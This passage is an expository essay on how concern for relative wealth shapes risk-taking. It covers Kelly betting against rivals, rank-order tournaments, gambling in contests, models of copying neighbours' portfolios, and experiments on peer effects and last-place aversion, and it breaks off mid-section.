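Now suppose only one toss remains. The gambler has 100, and a rival with 110 is staking 20 per cent of his wealth on heads. He will finish with 132 or 88. If she also stakes 20 per cent on heads, she will finish with 120 or 80, behind him either way.

If she stakes 33 instead, heads leaves her with 133 against his 132, so she finishes ahead with a probability of 0.6. Any stake over 32 gives her the same chance. A stake under 12 puts her ahead if the coin lands tails, but that happens only 40 per cent of the time. No stake puts her ahead after both results, and with any stake from 12 to 32, including the Kelly stake, she is never ahead.

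Most of the change comes from her objective. With one toss left, a gambler with logarithmic utility would still stake 20 per cent. A gambler who only wants to finish ahead doesn't care whether she loses by 8 or by 21, so she can risk a larger loss on tails for a narrow lead on heads.

The horizon matters because a higher growth rate takes time to overcome a head start. Suppose the rival starts with 110 and stakes 40 per cent of his fortune on every toss, while she starts with 100 and stakes 20 per cent of hers. She has about an 82 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and a chance above 99.9 per cent after 1,000. But extra time does not help her against a rival who also stakes 20 per cent on the same tosses, because each toss multiplies both fortunes by the same factor and hers stays at ten-elevenths of his.

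### In what sense Kelly betting beats every rival

Robert Bell and Thomas Cover showed that Kelly betting also has advantages over a single period. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, prove that if S* is the wealth of a Kelly investor and S is the wealth of anyone who starts with the same amount and has the same investments available, then

E(S/S*) ≤ 1

In the coin example, a rival who stakes a fraction f of his wealth has (1 + f)/1.2 times the Kelly bettor's wealth after heads and (1 − f)/0.8 times after tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these ratios are (1 + f)/2 and (1 − f)/2, which add up to 1 whatever he stakes.

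Average wealth ratios cannot rank every pair of strategies. The wealth of a gambler who stakes 40 per cent averages 1.08 times that of one who stakes nothing, but the reverse ratio averages 1.10. The Kelly stake avoids this problem because the ratio of any other strategy's wealth to the Kelly gambler's averages at most 1. Bell and Cover suggest that this may partly answer Samuelson's worry that such comparisons cannot identify a best portfolio.

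The bound limits how often a rival can win by a wide margin. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) points out that the probability that a rival ends with more than t times the Kelly investor's wealth is at most 1/t. He has at most an even chance of ending with more than twice as much, and at most a one in ten chance of more than ten times as much.

But he can win by a narrow margin almost every time. In a version of Cover and Thomas's example, investors can hold cash or buy a stock that returns 1.01 times the investment 99 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. The stock loses a little on average, so the Kelly investor holds only cash. A rival who puts everything into the stock has a 99 per cent chance of finishing a single period ahead of her. If he keeps doing this, he is more likely to be ruined than ahead after 69 periods, but that doesn't help her in a contest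 that lasts one period.

### Why the contest needs an initial gamble

*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, which Bell and Cover first published in 1980, solves this problem by letting both investors gamble with their starting money before they invest it. Each may exchange one unit for any random amount that is never negative and averages no more than one. If an investor draws an amount between 0 and 2, with every amount equally likely, and then invests it by Kelly's rule, no rival can finish ahead more than half the time.

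Suppose the Kelly investor makes this draw and then holds cash, while her rival puts one unit into the stock. He finishes ahead only if the stock pays and she has drawn less than 1.01. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.505, or 49.995 per cent, compared with 99 per cent before.

The draw works because it makes a small lead worth little, whereas without it a lead of 1 per cent wins as surely as a larger one. With the draw, the rival's chance of winning is half the ratio of his wealth to what one unit would have earned under Kelly's rule, up to a ratio of 2. An extra 1 per cent therefore raises his chance by only half a percentage point. Since his average ratio cannot exceed 1, his overall chance of winning cannot exceed one half.

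However, someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the draw because it is a fair gamble. It lowers the expected logarithm of her wealth by about 0.31, which is what she would gain from 15 tosses of the coin at the Kelly stake. She makes the draw only once, so it does not change her long-run growth rate, but it can leave her with almost nothing.

Stiffelman argues that Kelly betting is objectively the best way to invest, partly because it is competitively optimal "even over the short term". The claim about competition is true if investors compete over the average ratio of their wealth to a rival's. If they compete only to finish ahead, it is true of how they invest but not of their overall attitude to risk, because they must also accept a gamble that Kelly's rule would reject.

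Bell and Cover's 1988 paper extends the result to any contest in which an investor's payoff never falls as the ratio of their wealth to their rival's rises. Both investors should still follow Kelly's rule, and only the initial gamble depends on the contest's payoffs. Investors who start with equal wealth need no gamble if each wants to maximize their expected share of the combined wealth. The result also holds over many periods, even when the investors can watch each other's progress.

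When one investor starts ahead, the poorer one needs a riskier gamble. If they start with 110 and 100, then under Bell and Cover's formula the richer investor draws a random amount between 0 and 220. The poorer one takes a one-in-eleven chance of losing everything and otherwise draws from the same range. She finishes ahead about 45 per cent of the time.

Alpern and Howard extended one of Bell and Cover's results to games in which players try to maximize their rank in a list. More competitors call for more extreme gambles. If ten equally rich players compete for first place, the corresponding draw can multiply a player's wealth by up to ten but leaves half of the players with less than 2 per cent of what they had. Similar long shots succeed in Dekel and Scotchmer's larger groups.

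### Maximizing a share of wealth

Relative wealth can also mean a share of the total, which depends on the size of the gap between competitors. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, study two investors who divide their money between the same two assets. One starts with a share λ of their joint wealth. She takes her rival's allocation as given and chooses her own to maximize her expected share after one period,

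E[λa / (λa + (1 − λ)b)]

Here a and b are the factors by which her wealth and her rival's wealth grow. This is the share equation used earlier for types, with wealth in place of offspring.

Lo and colleagues prove that an investor should bet the Kelly stake if her rival does, however rich or poor she is. Kelly betting by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If the rival departs slightly from the Kelly stake, the investor should depart in the same direction if she is richer and in the opposite direction if she is poorer. If they are equally rich, she should stay very close to the Kelly stake. When she departs in the same direction as her rival, she should never go further than the rival does.

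Applied to the coin toss, the model gives these best stakes:

| Rival's stake | Her best stake with 30% of joint wealth | With 50% | With 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.8% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 7.8% | 20.7% | 26.2% |

A poor investor contributes little to the pair's total wealth, so her share depends mainly on how much she has compared with her rival. If he stakes 40 per cent of his money, he is poor after tails, and each unit she holds then adds more to her share than it would after heads. She therefore stakes little, so that she has more money if the coin lands tails. A rich investor's share falls most when her rival wins and she has bet little, so she moves some way toward his stake.

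These adjustments can be large but bring little benefit. Suppose an investor has 30 per cent of the wealth and her rival stakes 40 per cent. If she stakes 20 per cent, her expected share is 30.66 per cent. Cutting her stake to 7.8 per cent raises that share only to 30.77 per cent.

Lo and colleagues prove the pattern only for rivals who bet close to the Kelly stake. Orr's related model, in *Evolution, finance, and the population genetics of relative wealth*, uses an approximation from population genetics to extend the pattern to rivals who bet further from that stake. The approximation is good but not perfect. Lo and colleagues found a case in which an investor with 49 per cent of the wealth should bet slightly more cautiously than the Kelly stake when her rival bets much more cautiously.

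The pattern also holds over any fixed number of periods if both investors keep their stakes constant. If the contest continues indefinitely, the investor with the higher growth rate ends up with almost all the wealth, whatever the starting shares. Any stake with a higher growth rate than the rival's is enough, even if it is not the Kelly stake. Against a rival who stakes 40 per cent on the coin, a gambler who stakes 5 per cent eventually takes almost everything, as does one who stakes 20 per cent. Only the Kelly stake guarantees a growth rate at least as high as the rival's, whatever the rival does.

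Lo and colleagues offer no data, but they propose an experiment with fruit flies that can lay eggs on two scented foods. In every generation, experimenters would keep 100 eggs from one food and, with equal probability, either none or 200 from the other. By varying the starting proportions of two groups of flies, they could see whether the larger group evolves different choices from the smaller one. Both foods would yield 100 eggs on average, so the Kelly stake is zero and flies could not become more cautious than Kelly. The test would be better if the risky food yielded more than 100 eggs on average.

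### When the two aims agree

An investor who wants a larger share of wealth and one who wants to finish ahead can make opposite choices in the same situation. A gambler with 100 against a Kelly bettor's 110 has 47.6 per cent of their joint wealth. If she stakes 20 per cent of her money, she keeps that share and finishes behind. If she stakes 33 per cent, her expected share falls to 47.4 per cent, but she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

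Betting for growth therefore suits competition over shares when the rival also bets for growth, and almost any competition when the rival bets badly and many rounds remain. It conflicts with competition for rank when a rival who bets just as well already has a lead. In that case, more time makes departing from the Kelly stake more attractive. With two tosses left, the gambler can finish ahead with a probability of 84 per cent by staking just over 32, then copying her rival's percentage stake if she wins or trying again with a larger stake if she loses. With three tosses she can reach 90 per cent, close to Bell and Cover's upper bound of 91 per cent for any number of tosses.

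However, she loses more if her plan fails. After two lost tosses she has about 30, whereas the Kelly stake would have left her with 64. Her plan also depends on the rival continuing to stake 20 per cent. If he can see her bets before placing his own, he can be certain of staying ahead by staking the same percentage as she does on each toss.

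## Contest models of competitors who are ahead or behind

The gambler in the coin-toss examples could catch her rival only by changing how much she bet. Employees who compete for a promotion can also work harder, and economists first studied such contests as a way to motivate them.

### Paying people by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyse a contest between two workers. Each worker's output is an average level μ, which she can raise at a cost C(μ), plus luck. The firm pays W₁ to the worker with the higher output and W₂ to the other, however close the result. Raising her average output by one unit raises a worker's chance of winning by g(0), the probability density of a tie between two equal workers. In equilibrium, each worker therefore chooses the level at which

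C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)

Effort depends on the gap between the prizes and not on how large they are.

For example, suppose two saleswomen each average 100 sales a month without special effort, and the effort of adding e sales is as bad for each as losing e²/2 dollars. If the firm pays $10 a sale, each adds 10 sales. Suppose instead that the firm pays by rank, and the difference in their luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 sales. One more sale raises a woman's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. A prize gap of $251 makes that worth $10 to her, so she again adds 10 sales. Prizes of about $1,225 and $975 cost the firm the same total as paying by the sale.

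Lazear and Rosen prove that paying workers by rank and paying them by output produce the same efficient effort when workers are risk-neutral. Paying by rank is useful when a firm can see who did better but cannot cheaply measure by how much. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills have not changed. Lazear and Rosen suggest that the president's salary is a prize that encourages managers to work hard while they are still junior.

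The scheme fails if luck matters too little. If the standard deviation were 2 sales, the formula would give a prize gap of only $50. A woman who made no special effort would almost certainly lose, which would cost her $25 on average, but she would save $50 worth of effort.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers cannot choose how much luck affects their output.

### Risk when ahead or behind

Suppose one contestant's average result is 10 points below her rival's, and the difference between their results is normally distributed. Her chance of winning depends on the standard deviation of that difference, which reflects the luck in both contestants' results.

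| Combined standard deviation | Trailing contestant wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% |
| 40 | 40% | 60% |

The trailing contestant, like the gambler with one toss left, benefits from more risk, while the leader benefits from less. The trailing contestant would even accept a lower average to get more risk. With a combined standard deviation of 40, she could fall another 30 points behind on average and still win 16 per cent of the time. But spreading her results symmetrically can never raise her chance of winning to 50 per cent.

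Each contestant controls only part of the combined risk. If their luck is independent and equally variable, a combined standard deviation of 10 means that each contestant's own is about 7.1. To raise the combined figure to 20, the trailing contestant must raise her own to 18.7. If the leader instead removes all the luck from his own results, the combined figure falls only to 7.1, and the trailing contestant still wins 8 per cent of the time.

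The leader can further reduce his risk of losing by making his luck resemble the trailing contestant's. If each contestant's result has a standard deviation of 10 and their luck is independent, she wins 24 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their results is 0.8, she wins only 6 per cent of the time, because most of the luck that helps her also helps him.

In *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest*, Rtischev describes a sailing example from Debra Aron and Edward Lazear. Nearby boats get the same wind, so the leader should copy the follower's course even if he thinks another course is faster. The follower should steer away from the leader, even onto a course she expects to be slower.

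*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) finds that contestants should maximize variability when they are in a weak position and minimize it when they are in a strong one. When they are only slightly ahead or behind, an intermediate level is sometimes best.

### How many contestants win

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) shows that when more than two otherwise equal contestants compete, they should prefer more risk if fewer than half of them win a prize and less risk if more than half do.

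Suppose the results in a large field are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how a contestant with the same average fares if she changes only her own standard deviation.

| Share of field that wins | Result needed | Chance with standard deviation 5 | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 112.8 | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| Top 50% | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
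| Top 90% | 87.2 | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

When only the top tenth win, an average result earns nothing, so a competitor needs a better chance of a very good one. Long shots gained a similar advantage in Dekel and Scotchmer's larger groups. A competitor only has to avoid a very bad result when nine-tenths win, because an average one is enough.

Gaba and colleagues find that this advice holds whatever the other contestants do. If everyone in the first row doubles their standard deviation to 20, the result needed to win rises to 125.6 and everyone still has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A contestant who kept a standard deviation of 10 would then win only 0.5 per cent of the time.

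They also find that contestants should differ from their rivals when few contestants win, and resemble them when many do. Suppose everyone's results have a standard deviation of 10, with a shared market contributing a standard deviation of 8 and individual luck one of 6. A contestant who moves to an unrelated market with the same average and the same overall risk raises her chance of finishing in the top tenth from 10 to 27 per cent. If nine-tenths of the field win, the same move lowers her chance of winning from 90 to 73 per cent.

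A penalty for coming last has the same effect as a prize for everyone else. If a firm dismisses the worst of ten equally good salespeople, nine keep their jobs, so all ten should be cautious. In a contest between two people, however, a penalty for the loser creates the same incentives as a prize for the winner.

Penalties can also change who works hardest. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) find that stronger players exert more effort than weaker ones if the winner takes everything, but less if only the last-placed player gets nothing.

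When contestants differ in ability, whether a contestant gains from taking more risk depends on whether her average is above or below the result needed to win. Suppose nine-tenths of the field win, so the result needed is 87.2. A contestant who averages 92 is well behind the typical rival, but doubling her standard deviation from 10 to 20 would cut her chance of winning from 68 to 59 per cent. The same change would raise the chance of a contestant who averages 80 from 24 to 36 per cent. The rule that people who are behind should gamble therefore applies only to those whose average result is too low to win a prize or avoid a penalty.

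### Why equal contestants might choose high risk

If two equal contestants work equally hard, extra risk does not change either one's odds of winning, but it can save them effort. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets contestants in Lazear and Rosen's tournament choose risk as well as effort. In the unique equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort.

Suppose the two saleswomen first choose how risky their methods are and then decide how hard to work for the $251 prize gap. If they raise the combined standard deviation from 10 to 20, an extra sale raises a woman's chance of winning by 2 percentage points instead of 4. Each then adds 5 sales instead of 10, and her effort costs $12.50 instead of $50. Both are better off because each still wins half the time, but the firm makes fewer sales. At a standard deviation of 40, each adds 2.5 sales.

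Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. An unusually high result can then lose, as an unusually low one can, so extra risk is no longer attractive. Hvide shows this rule can sustain low risk and high effort, and suggests it may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

Equal contestants might not choose high risk if they misjudge their ability. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that two players who each wrongly believe they are the favourite can choose less risk than rational players would, because each wants to protect the lead they think they have.

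The conclusion that risk reduces effort also depends on what contestants can gamble with. In Hvide's model, they can add risk no matter how little they produce. In *Gambling in Contests*, Ryvkin and colleagues (2022) instead let contestants take any fair gamble with their output as long as it cannot fall below zero, so a contestant who has produced nothing has nothing to stake. The paper shows that gambling can increase both effort and earnings compared with a contest that has no luck.

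For example, suppose ten contestants compete for a single prize of $1,000, with the same effort costs as the saleswomen. Without gambling, they choose their effort at random in the symmetric equilibrium. They average 8.1 units of output each, and their combined effort costs average $1,000, the full value of the prize. If they can gamble, each produces 10 units at a cost of $50 and then stakes them at long odds. Each wins a tenth of the time, so the average gain is $50 after effort costs.

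Spreading the prize money among more contestants may not increase effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) find in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that when contestants choose both their effort and the distribution of their luck, a single prize for the best performer produces the highest expected effort under a wide variety of cost functions.

### Gambling that loses money on average

Contestants may also keep gambling when the odds are against them. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) illustrates this with casino tournaments, in which players pay an entry fee and receive equal numbers of chips to gamble with. The player who finishes with the most chips wins the prize.

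Suppose two players have 100 chips each, cannot see each other's totals, and compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes with more chips. If one does not bet, the other can bet one chip at a time on red at an American roulette wheel until she has either 101 chips or none. She loses about 9 chips on average, but her chance of winning the prize rises from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. Both players keeping their chips is therefore not an equilibrium.

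In Seel and Strack's model, each player's wealth changes randomly and continuously, and tends to fall. A player can stop at any time and must stop if her wealth reaches zero. In equilibrium, no player can gain by stopping earlier or later. Feng and Hobson (2016) note in *Gambling in contests with random initial law* that if the gamble is fair and there are two players, each player's final wealth is equally likely to be any amount between zero and twice the starting amount. This is the same distribution as Bell and Cover's initial draw.

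Losses are largest when the gamble's odds are moderately bad. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, calculate the model's predictions for two players who start with 15 units and gain or lose one unit every quarter of a second.

| Chance that each step is a gain | Predicted playing time | Predicted average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 30.7 seconds | 14.54 |
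| 47% | 10.8 seconds | 13.71 |
| 33.75% | 0.7 seconds | 14.53 |

As the odds improve, players lose less per second but play for longer. Between the worst odds and the middle ones, the longer playing time outweighs the slower losses, so total losses rise. An investor whose fund managers compete for a single bonus could lose more when investment opportunities are slightly bad than when they are terrible. Seel and Strack point out that paying managers in proportion to their results would avoid this problem.

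Their result depends on players being able to react to their own gains and losses. If both had to choose a stopping time in advance, they would stop immediately. The odds are against them, so any fixed period of play would be more likely to leave them below their starting wealth than above it.

A player who starts behind takes more risk. Suppose one player has 15 units, the other has 12, and each step is a gain 47 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the poorer player keeps playing until she has 15 units or nothing, and if she reaches 15, she plays as her rival does. In 36 per cent of contests she loses everything before reaching 15, and in 32 per cent she wins. On average she loses 27 per cent of her wealth, compared with 9 per cent for her rival.

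### Rivals who respond

Leaders sometimes take risks when they can respond to a rival's gamble. In Rtischev's model, two players can bet on separate draws of the same lottery. Suppose the richer player has 5 units and the poorer one has 3, and a bet has a 30 per cent chance of winning twice the stake. The bet loses money on average, but if the poorer player stakes 1.01 units and wins, she will have 5.02 and overtake a rival who has not bet.

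If the richer player knows about this bet, he should stake 0.02 units himself. If both bets win, he stays ahead with 5.04 units. The poorer player can then finish first only if she wins her bet and he loses his, so his bet cuts her chance from 30 to 21 per cent. A larger bet would not help her, because he could match it.

If there are several prizes, a leader's response can help the trailing player. Rtischev considers three players competing for two equal prizes, with a 40 per cent chance of winning each bet. If the poorest player bets just enough to overtake the second richest, only that rival needs to respond, and her chance of a prize is 24 per cent. If she bets enough to overtake the richest, both rivals bet to defend their positions. She then gets a prize if she wins her bet and at least one of them loses, a chance of about 34 per cent.

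A leader may also take risks when his lead is small. Seel and Strack describe a model by Axel Anderson and Luis Cabral in which two players watch each other and can switch between a risky and a safe strategy at any time. Both choose the risky strategy until one player's lead passes a threshold, and the leader then switches to the safe one.

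## When relative wealth concerns lead people to copy one another

The leader in a sailing race copies the boat behind him because he is more likely to keep his lead if both boats have the same luck. Investors who dislike falling behind their neighbours have a similar reason to buy what their neighbours buy, even when nobody is ahead.

Suppose two neighbours have 100 each. Each holds either cash, which keeps its value, or a stock that ends at 150 or 50 with equal probability. Each neighbour's utility is the square root of her wealth, adjusted for how she compares with the other. If falling behind matters more to her, she loses 0.04 for each unit she is behind and gains 0.01 for each unit she is ahead. If getting ahead matters more, she loses 0.01 for each unit behind and gains 0.04 for each unit ahead.

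| Her choice | Neighbour's choice | Expected utility without comparison | If falling behind matters more | If getting ahead matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stock | Cash | 9.66 | 8.91 | 10.41 |
| Cash | Stock | 10 | 9.25 | 10.75 |
| Stock | Stock | 9.66 | 9.66 | 9.66 |

A woman who makes no comparison always holds cash, because the stock is only a fair gamble. If falling behind matters more, she does whatever her neighbour does. If her neighbour owns the stock, holding cash is risky, because it leaves her 50 behind whenever the stock rises. Both women can therefore end up holding the stock, although they would be better off if both held cash. They might keep the stock even if it paid 146 or 46, an average loss of 4 per cent, because neither would want to be the first to sell.

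If getting ahead matters more, she does the opposite of her neighbour, taking the gamble only when her neighbour avoids it.

### Competition for scarce local goods

In a 2004 model by Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer, people care only about what they consume, not about status, yet they still copy one another. Some of what they consume is local and in limited supply. Rigoglioso (2007) explains in an article for Stanford's business school that houses and daycare cost more where the residents are richer, so a family can become worse off when its neighbours make money.

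For example, suppose ten families with wealth of 100 each will later bid for nine houses. Nine of the families buy the stock. If the tenth holds cash, the others outbid it whenever the stock rises, so it has a 50 per cent chance of getting a house. If it also buys the stock, all ten have equal wealth and it has a 90 per cent chance. A family that wants only a house therefore behaves as if it were afraid of falling behind.

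The result depends on how scarce the houses are. If there were only one house, copying the others would give the tenth family a 10 per cent chance of getting it, while holding cash would still give the family a 50 per cent chance. Gaba and colleagues likewise found that contestants should resemble their rivals when many win and differ from them when few do.

Families would have no reason to copy one another's investments if they could fix the future price of their housing today. In the 2004 model, they cannot fully do this because the people who own the local resources cannot borrow freely, and so trade too little in financial markets to offer families that protection. Residents may then choose the same risky portfolio even if the economy as a whole faces no risk. Everyone would be better off if they all diversified, but a family that diversifies alone may be unable to afford local goods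 when its neighbours do well. If some residents hold too much of one stock out of habit or loyalty, more calculating neighbours may do the same.

### Holding assets that cost too much

The same fear can sustain a bubble. In a 2008 model by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, members of a generation compete for future investment opportunities instead of houses. If most of them grow rich, they bid up the price of these opportunities, and anyone who stayed out of the boom can afford less. An investor may therefore keep a stock she knows is overpriced. Selling it would make her richer on average, but poorer than her competitors if the boom continued.

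In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer apply the idea to new technologies. They show that rational, risk-averse investors can put so much money into a technology that its expected return becomes negative.

DeMarzo told Rigoglioso that investments of this kind typically fail seven times in eight. Suppose each family in the housing example can put 10 of its 100 into a venture that pays 70 one time in eight and nothing otherwise. On average, the venture loses an eighth of the stake. If the other nine families invest, a family that stays out is richer than they are seven times in eight, so it has an 87.5 per cent chance of a house. Joining them raises its chance to 90 per cent. With five families and four houses, joining would give it only an 80 per cent chance, so it should stay out.

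Rigoglioso cites the fibre-optic networks that telecommunications companies built in the late 1990s as an example of such a boom. By 2003 these networks had lost more than 90 per cent of their peak value. The episode fits the model, but the companies may have overestimated demand, or their managers may have thought that failing along with everyone else was safer for their careers.

Haruvy's *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets* offers experimental support for the 2008 model. Bubbles in laboratory markets were larger when traders learned the highest payoff in their market than when they could compare themselves only with someone who had done worse. However, Haruvy suggests that traders who saw the highest payoff may have seen their own results as losses and taken more risk to recover. Traders who think they are behind could gamble in this way without wanting to hold what others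 hold.

### Getting ahead with risks that others don't share

Many wealthy people keep much of their money in a single private business, even though such a business seems to return no more on average than a diversified holding of public shares. Copying cannot explain this choice, because the business exposes its owner to a risk that the neighbours do not share. Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, explains it by a wish to get ahead of others.

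In the one-period version of his model, a household with wealth W in an economy with average wealth A has utility

U = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + η·A^(−γ)·W

The first term is ordinary concave utility from consumption, and γ measures its curvature. The second is utility from status, and η measures its importance. Status rises in a straight line with the household's own wealth, so it matters more, relative to consumption, to the rich than to the poor. An extra unit of wealth is worth

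W^(−γ) + η·A^(−γ)

This falls as A rises, so money is worth more to the household when other people are doing badly. The household therefore prefers assets that do not rise and fall with everyone else's.

Roussanov measures this preference with two coefficients. One is the usual coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. The other measures the household's additional dislike of risks that move with average wealth. With γ = 10 and η = 1, his formulas give these values:

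| Household's wealth compared with the average | Aversion to any risk to its wealth | Additional aversion to shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 120% | 1.4 | 8.6 |

The richest of these households is therefore willing to take large risks of its own but wary of the stock market. Its utility is concave, so it still refuses fair gambles and holds a private business only because the business earns more on average than a safe asset.

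Roussanov fitted a fuller version of the model to average American holdings. It predicts that the richest 1 per cent hold 83 per cent of their risky assets in private businesses, while a comparable model without status predicts about 10 per cent at every level of wealth. In survey data from 2001, the single largest holding made up 37 per cent of the richest group's shares and similar assets, and all undiversified holdings together made up 77 per cent. But the status model predicts that the richest households hold 98 per cent of their wealth in risky assets, while the actual figure for those who owned shares was 63 per cent.

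Luck and illiquidity could also explain the data. Owners whose businesses succeed become rich, and if they cannot easily sell, their wealth stays concentrated. Roussanov accepts that this may account for some of the pattern, but argues that the difficulty of selling should have made these businesses less attractive in the first place.

In *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, Roussanov and Savor tested whether competition for marriage partners encourages risk-taking. They found that companies with unmarried chief executives had more volatile share prices and invested more aggressively, and that these differences were smaller for older executives. Cautious people might be more likely both to marry and to run a company conservatively, so Roussanov and Savor also used differences between states' divorce laws to predict who was married. The results held, although this method assumes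 that the laws did not affect companies' risk in other ways.

### What separates copying from gambling

In both kinds of model, the investor's choice depends on when an extra unit of wealth is most valuable to her. Suppose her own wealth is w, her neighbour's is v, and her utility is

U = u(w) + R(w − v)

R is her reward for being ahead or penalty for being behind. An extra unit of her own wealth is worth u′(w) + R′(w − v).

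If R is concave, R′ is larger when her lead is small or she is behind. She values money most when her neighbour is rich, so she copies her neighbour by choosing assets that rise with her neighbour's. If R is convex, she values money most when her neighbour is poor, so she wants assets that pay off when her neighbour's do not. Roussanov states the condition as the sign of a cross-derivative, which measures how other people's wealth changes the value of an extra unit of one's own. In this example it is −R″(w − v), which is positive when R is concave and she wants to keep up, and negative when R is convex and she wants to get ahead.

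As in Robson's model of rank, she accepts fair gambles only if the convexity of R outweighs the concavity of u. If it doesn't, she still prefers risks that her neighbour does not share, but only if their average return is high enough.

When the reward depends on the ratio of the two fortunes, w/v, whether she copies depends on how the reward compares with a logarithm. If the reward is logarithmic, the neighbour's wealth has no effect on the value to her of another unit of wealth, because ln(w/v) equals ln w − ln v. She copies if the reward flattens faster than a logarithm as the ratio rises, and stands apart if it flattens more slowly. She may therefore want to stand apart even when the reward is concave.

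The investor's current position matters because a reward can be concave in one range and convex in another. In the two-neighbour example, the reward of a woman who fears falling behind changes slope only where the two fortunes are equal. If her neighbour has 300 and holds the stock, she will be behind whatever she does, and each further unit behind lowers her reward by the same 0.04. Copying no longer protects her, so she holds cash. In a contest like the saleswoman's, where passing a rival wins a prize, a competitor slightly behind has reason to differ from the rival, and one slightly ahead has reason to copy.

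In that contest the person who is behind takes the unshared risk, whereas in Roussanov's model the rich take such risks because status matters more to them. Finding that rich investors hold unusual assets would therefore support his account of status, but it would not test the general condition.

### Separating copying from learning

When friends buy the same stock, one may have taken the other's purchase as a sign that the stock is good, as the forager in Samuelson's model might when she sees her neighbour's basket. To separate this learning from a concern for what the friend owns, researchers need cases in which the friend chooses an asset but does not get it.

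Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, worked with a Brazilian brokerage in 2012 to create this situation. Its brokers called 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives and offered them a new investment that they could not buy elsewhere or resell. The minimum purchase was 2,000 reais, about half the median client's monthly income. The brokers called one member of each pair first. If that person wanted to buy, a lottery with even odds determined whether the purchase went through.

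The brokers called the second member on the same day. Where the first had wanted to buy, Bursztyn and colleagues randomly varied what the second client heard:

| What the second client heard | Clients | Share who chose to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first client | 26 | 42% |
| The first client wanted to buy but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The first client wanted to buy and won the lottery | 28 | 93% |

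The second and third groups both learned that someone they knew had judged the investment worth buying. The rise from 42 to 71 per cent therefore measures the effect of learning this, and the further rise to 93 per cent measures the effect of that person owning the investment. If clients had mainly wanted to get ahead, they should have been more likely to buy when the other person could not. Career incentives are an unlikely explanation, because the clients were investing their own money and had no employer to impress.

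The pattern of learning was also plausible, since hearing about the other client's choice raised purchases by 58 percentage points among clients who rated their own financial knowledge as low but had no measurable effect on those who rated it higher.

The ownership effect depends on few people. In one group, 17 of 24 people bought, compared with 26 of 28 in the other. This gap of 22 percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If two fewer people in the group of 28 had bought, the gap would have been 15 points and no longer significant.

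The lottery may not have separated the motives completely either. In a follow-up survey, 74 per cent of clients in the last group said the other person's choice had improved their opinion of the investment, compared with 57 per cent of those whose friend or relative had lost the lottery. Some of the ownership effect could therefore be extra learning, but the difference was not statistically significant and almost disappeared after Bursztyn and colleagues adjusted for clients' characteristics. Some clients might also have felt guilty about buying what a friend had been denied.

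Another person's ownership of an investment can also influence buyers for reasons unrelated to relative wealth. Of the buyers in the last group who answered the survey, 60 per cent said that wanting to earn the same return as the other person had been a significant factor, 32 per cent cited fear of missing a return that the other might get, and 44 per cent cited being able to talk about the investment together. The survey took place months after the purchases and asked about these motives directly, which may have prompted some of the answers.

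The experiment is better evidence for a direct wish to keep up with friends and relatives than for the models of DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, because one friend's investment of a few thousand reais could hardly change the price of local houses. To test those models, researchers would need to compare places that differ in how scarce local goods are or how hard they are to buy in advance.

*Portfolio Diversification and City Agglomeration* reports that rural investors hold more diversified portfolios than urban ones. It finds little evidence that social competition or hedging explains poor diversification, and some evidence that city investors concentrate their holdings because they think they have better information.

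## Laboratory experiments on rank and risk-taking

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people take risks because they rank low or rank low because earlier risks went badly. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning ranks at random and then offering everyone the same gamble.

Experimenters still have to work out why a low-ranked person accepts a gamble. Suppose a woman has $10, ranks fourth of five players, and takes a gamble that could move her up to second. If second place pays a bonus, she may want the money, like the workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments. If it pays nothing extra, she may dislike being fourth. Or she may not care about rank, but feel that $10 is too little because another player has $15. Only a dislike of being fourth is a taste for rank. Experimenters can rule out the first motive by paying nothing for rank, but the other two are harder to separate.

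### Gambling to leave last place

In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) tested whether people take more risks to escape the bottom of a ranking. They divided 84 participants at a Harvard Business School laboratory into groups of six. In each of nine rounds, a computer randomly gave the six players different balances between $1.75 and $3.00 and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between a sure 13 cents and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 per cent chance of losing $1. The lottery paid 12.5 cents on average, almost the same as the sure payment.

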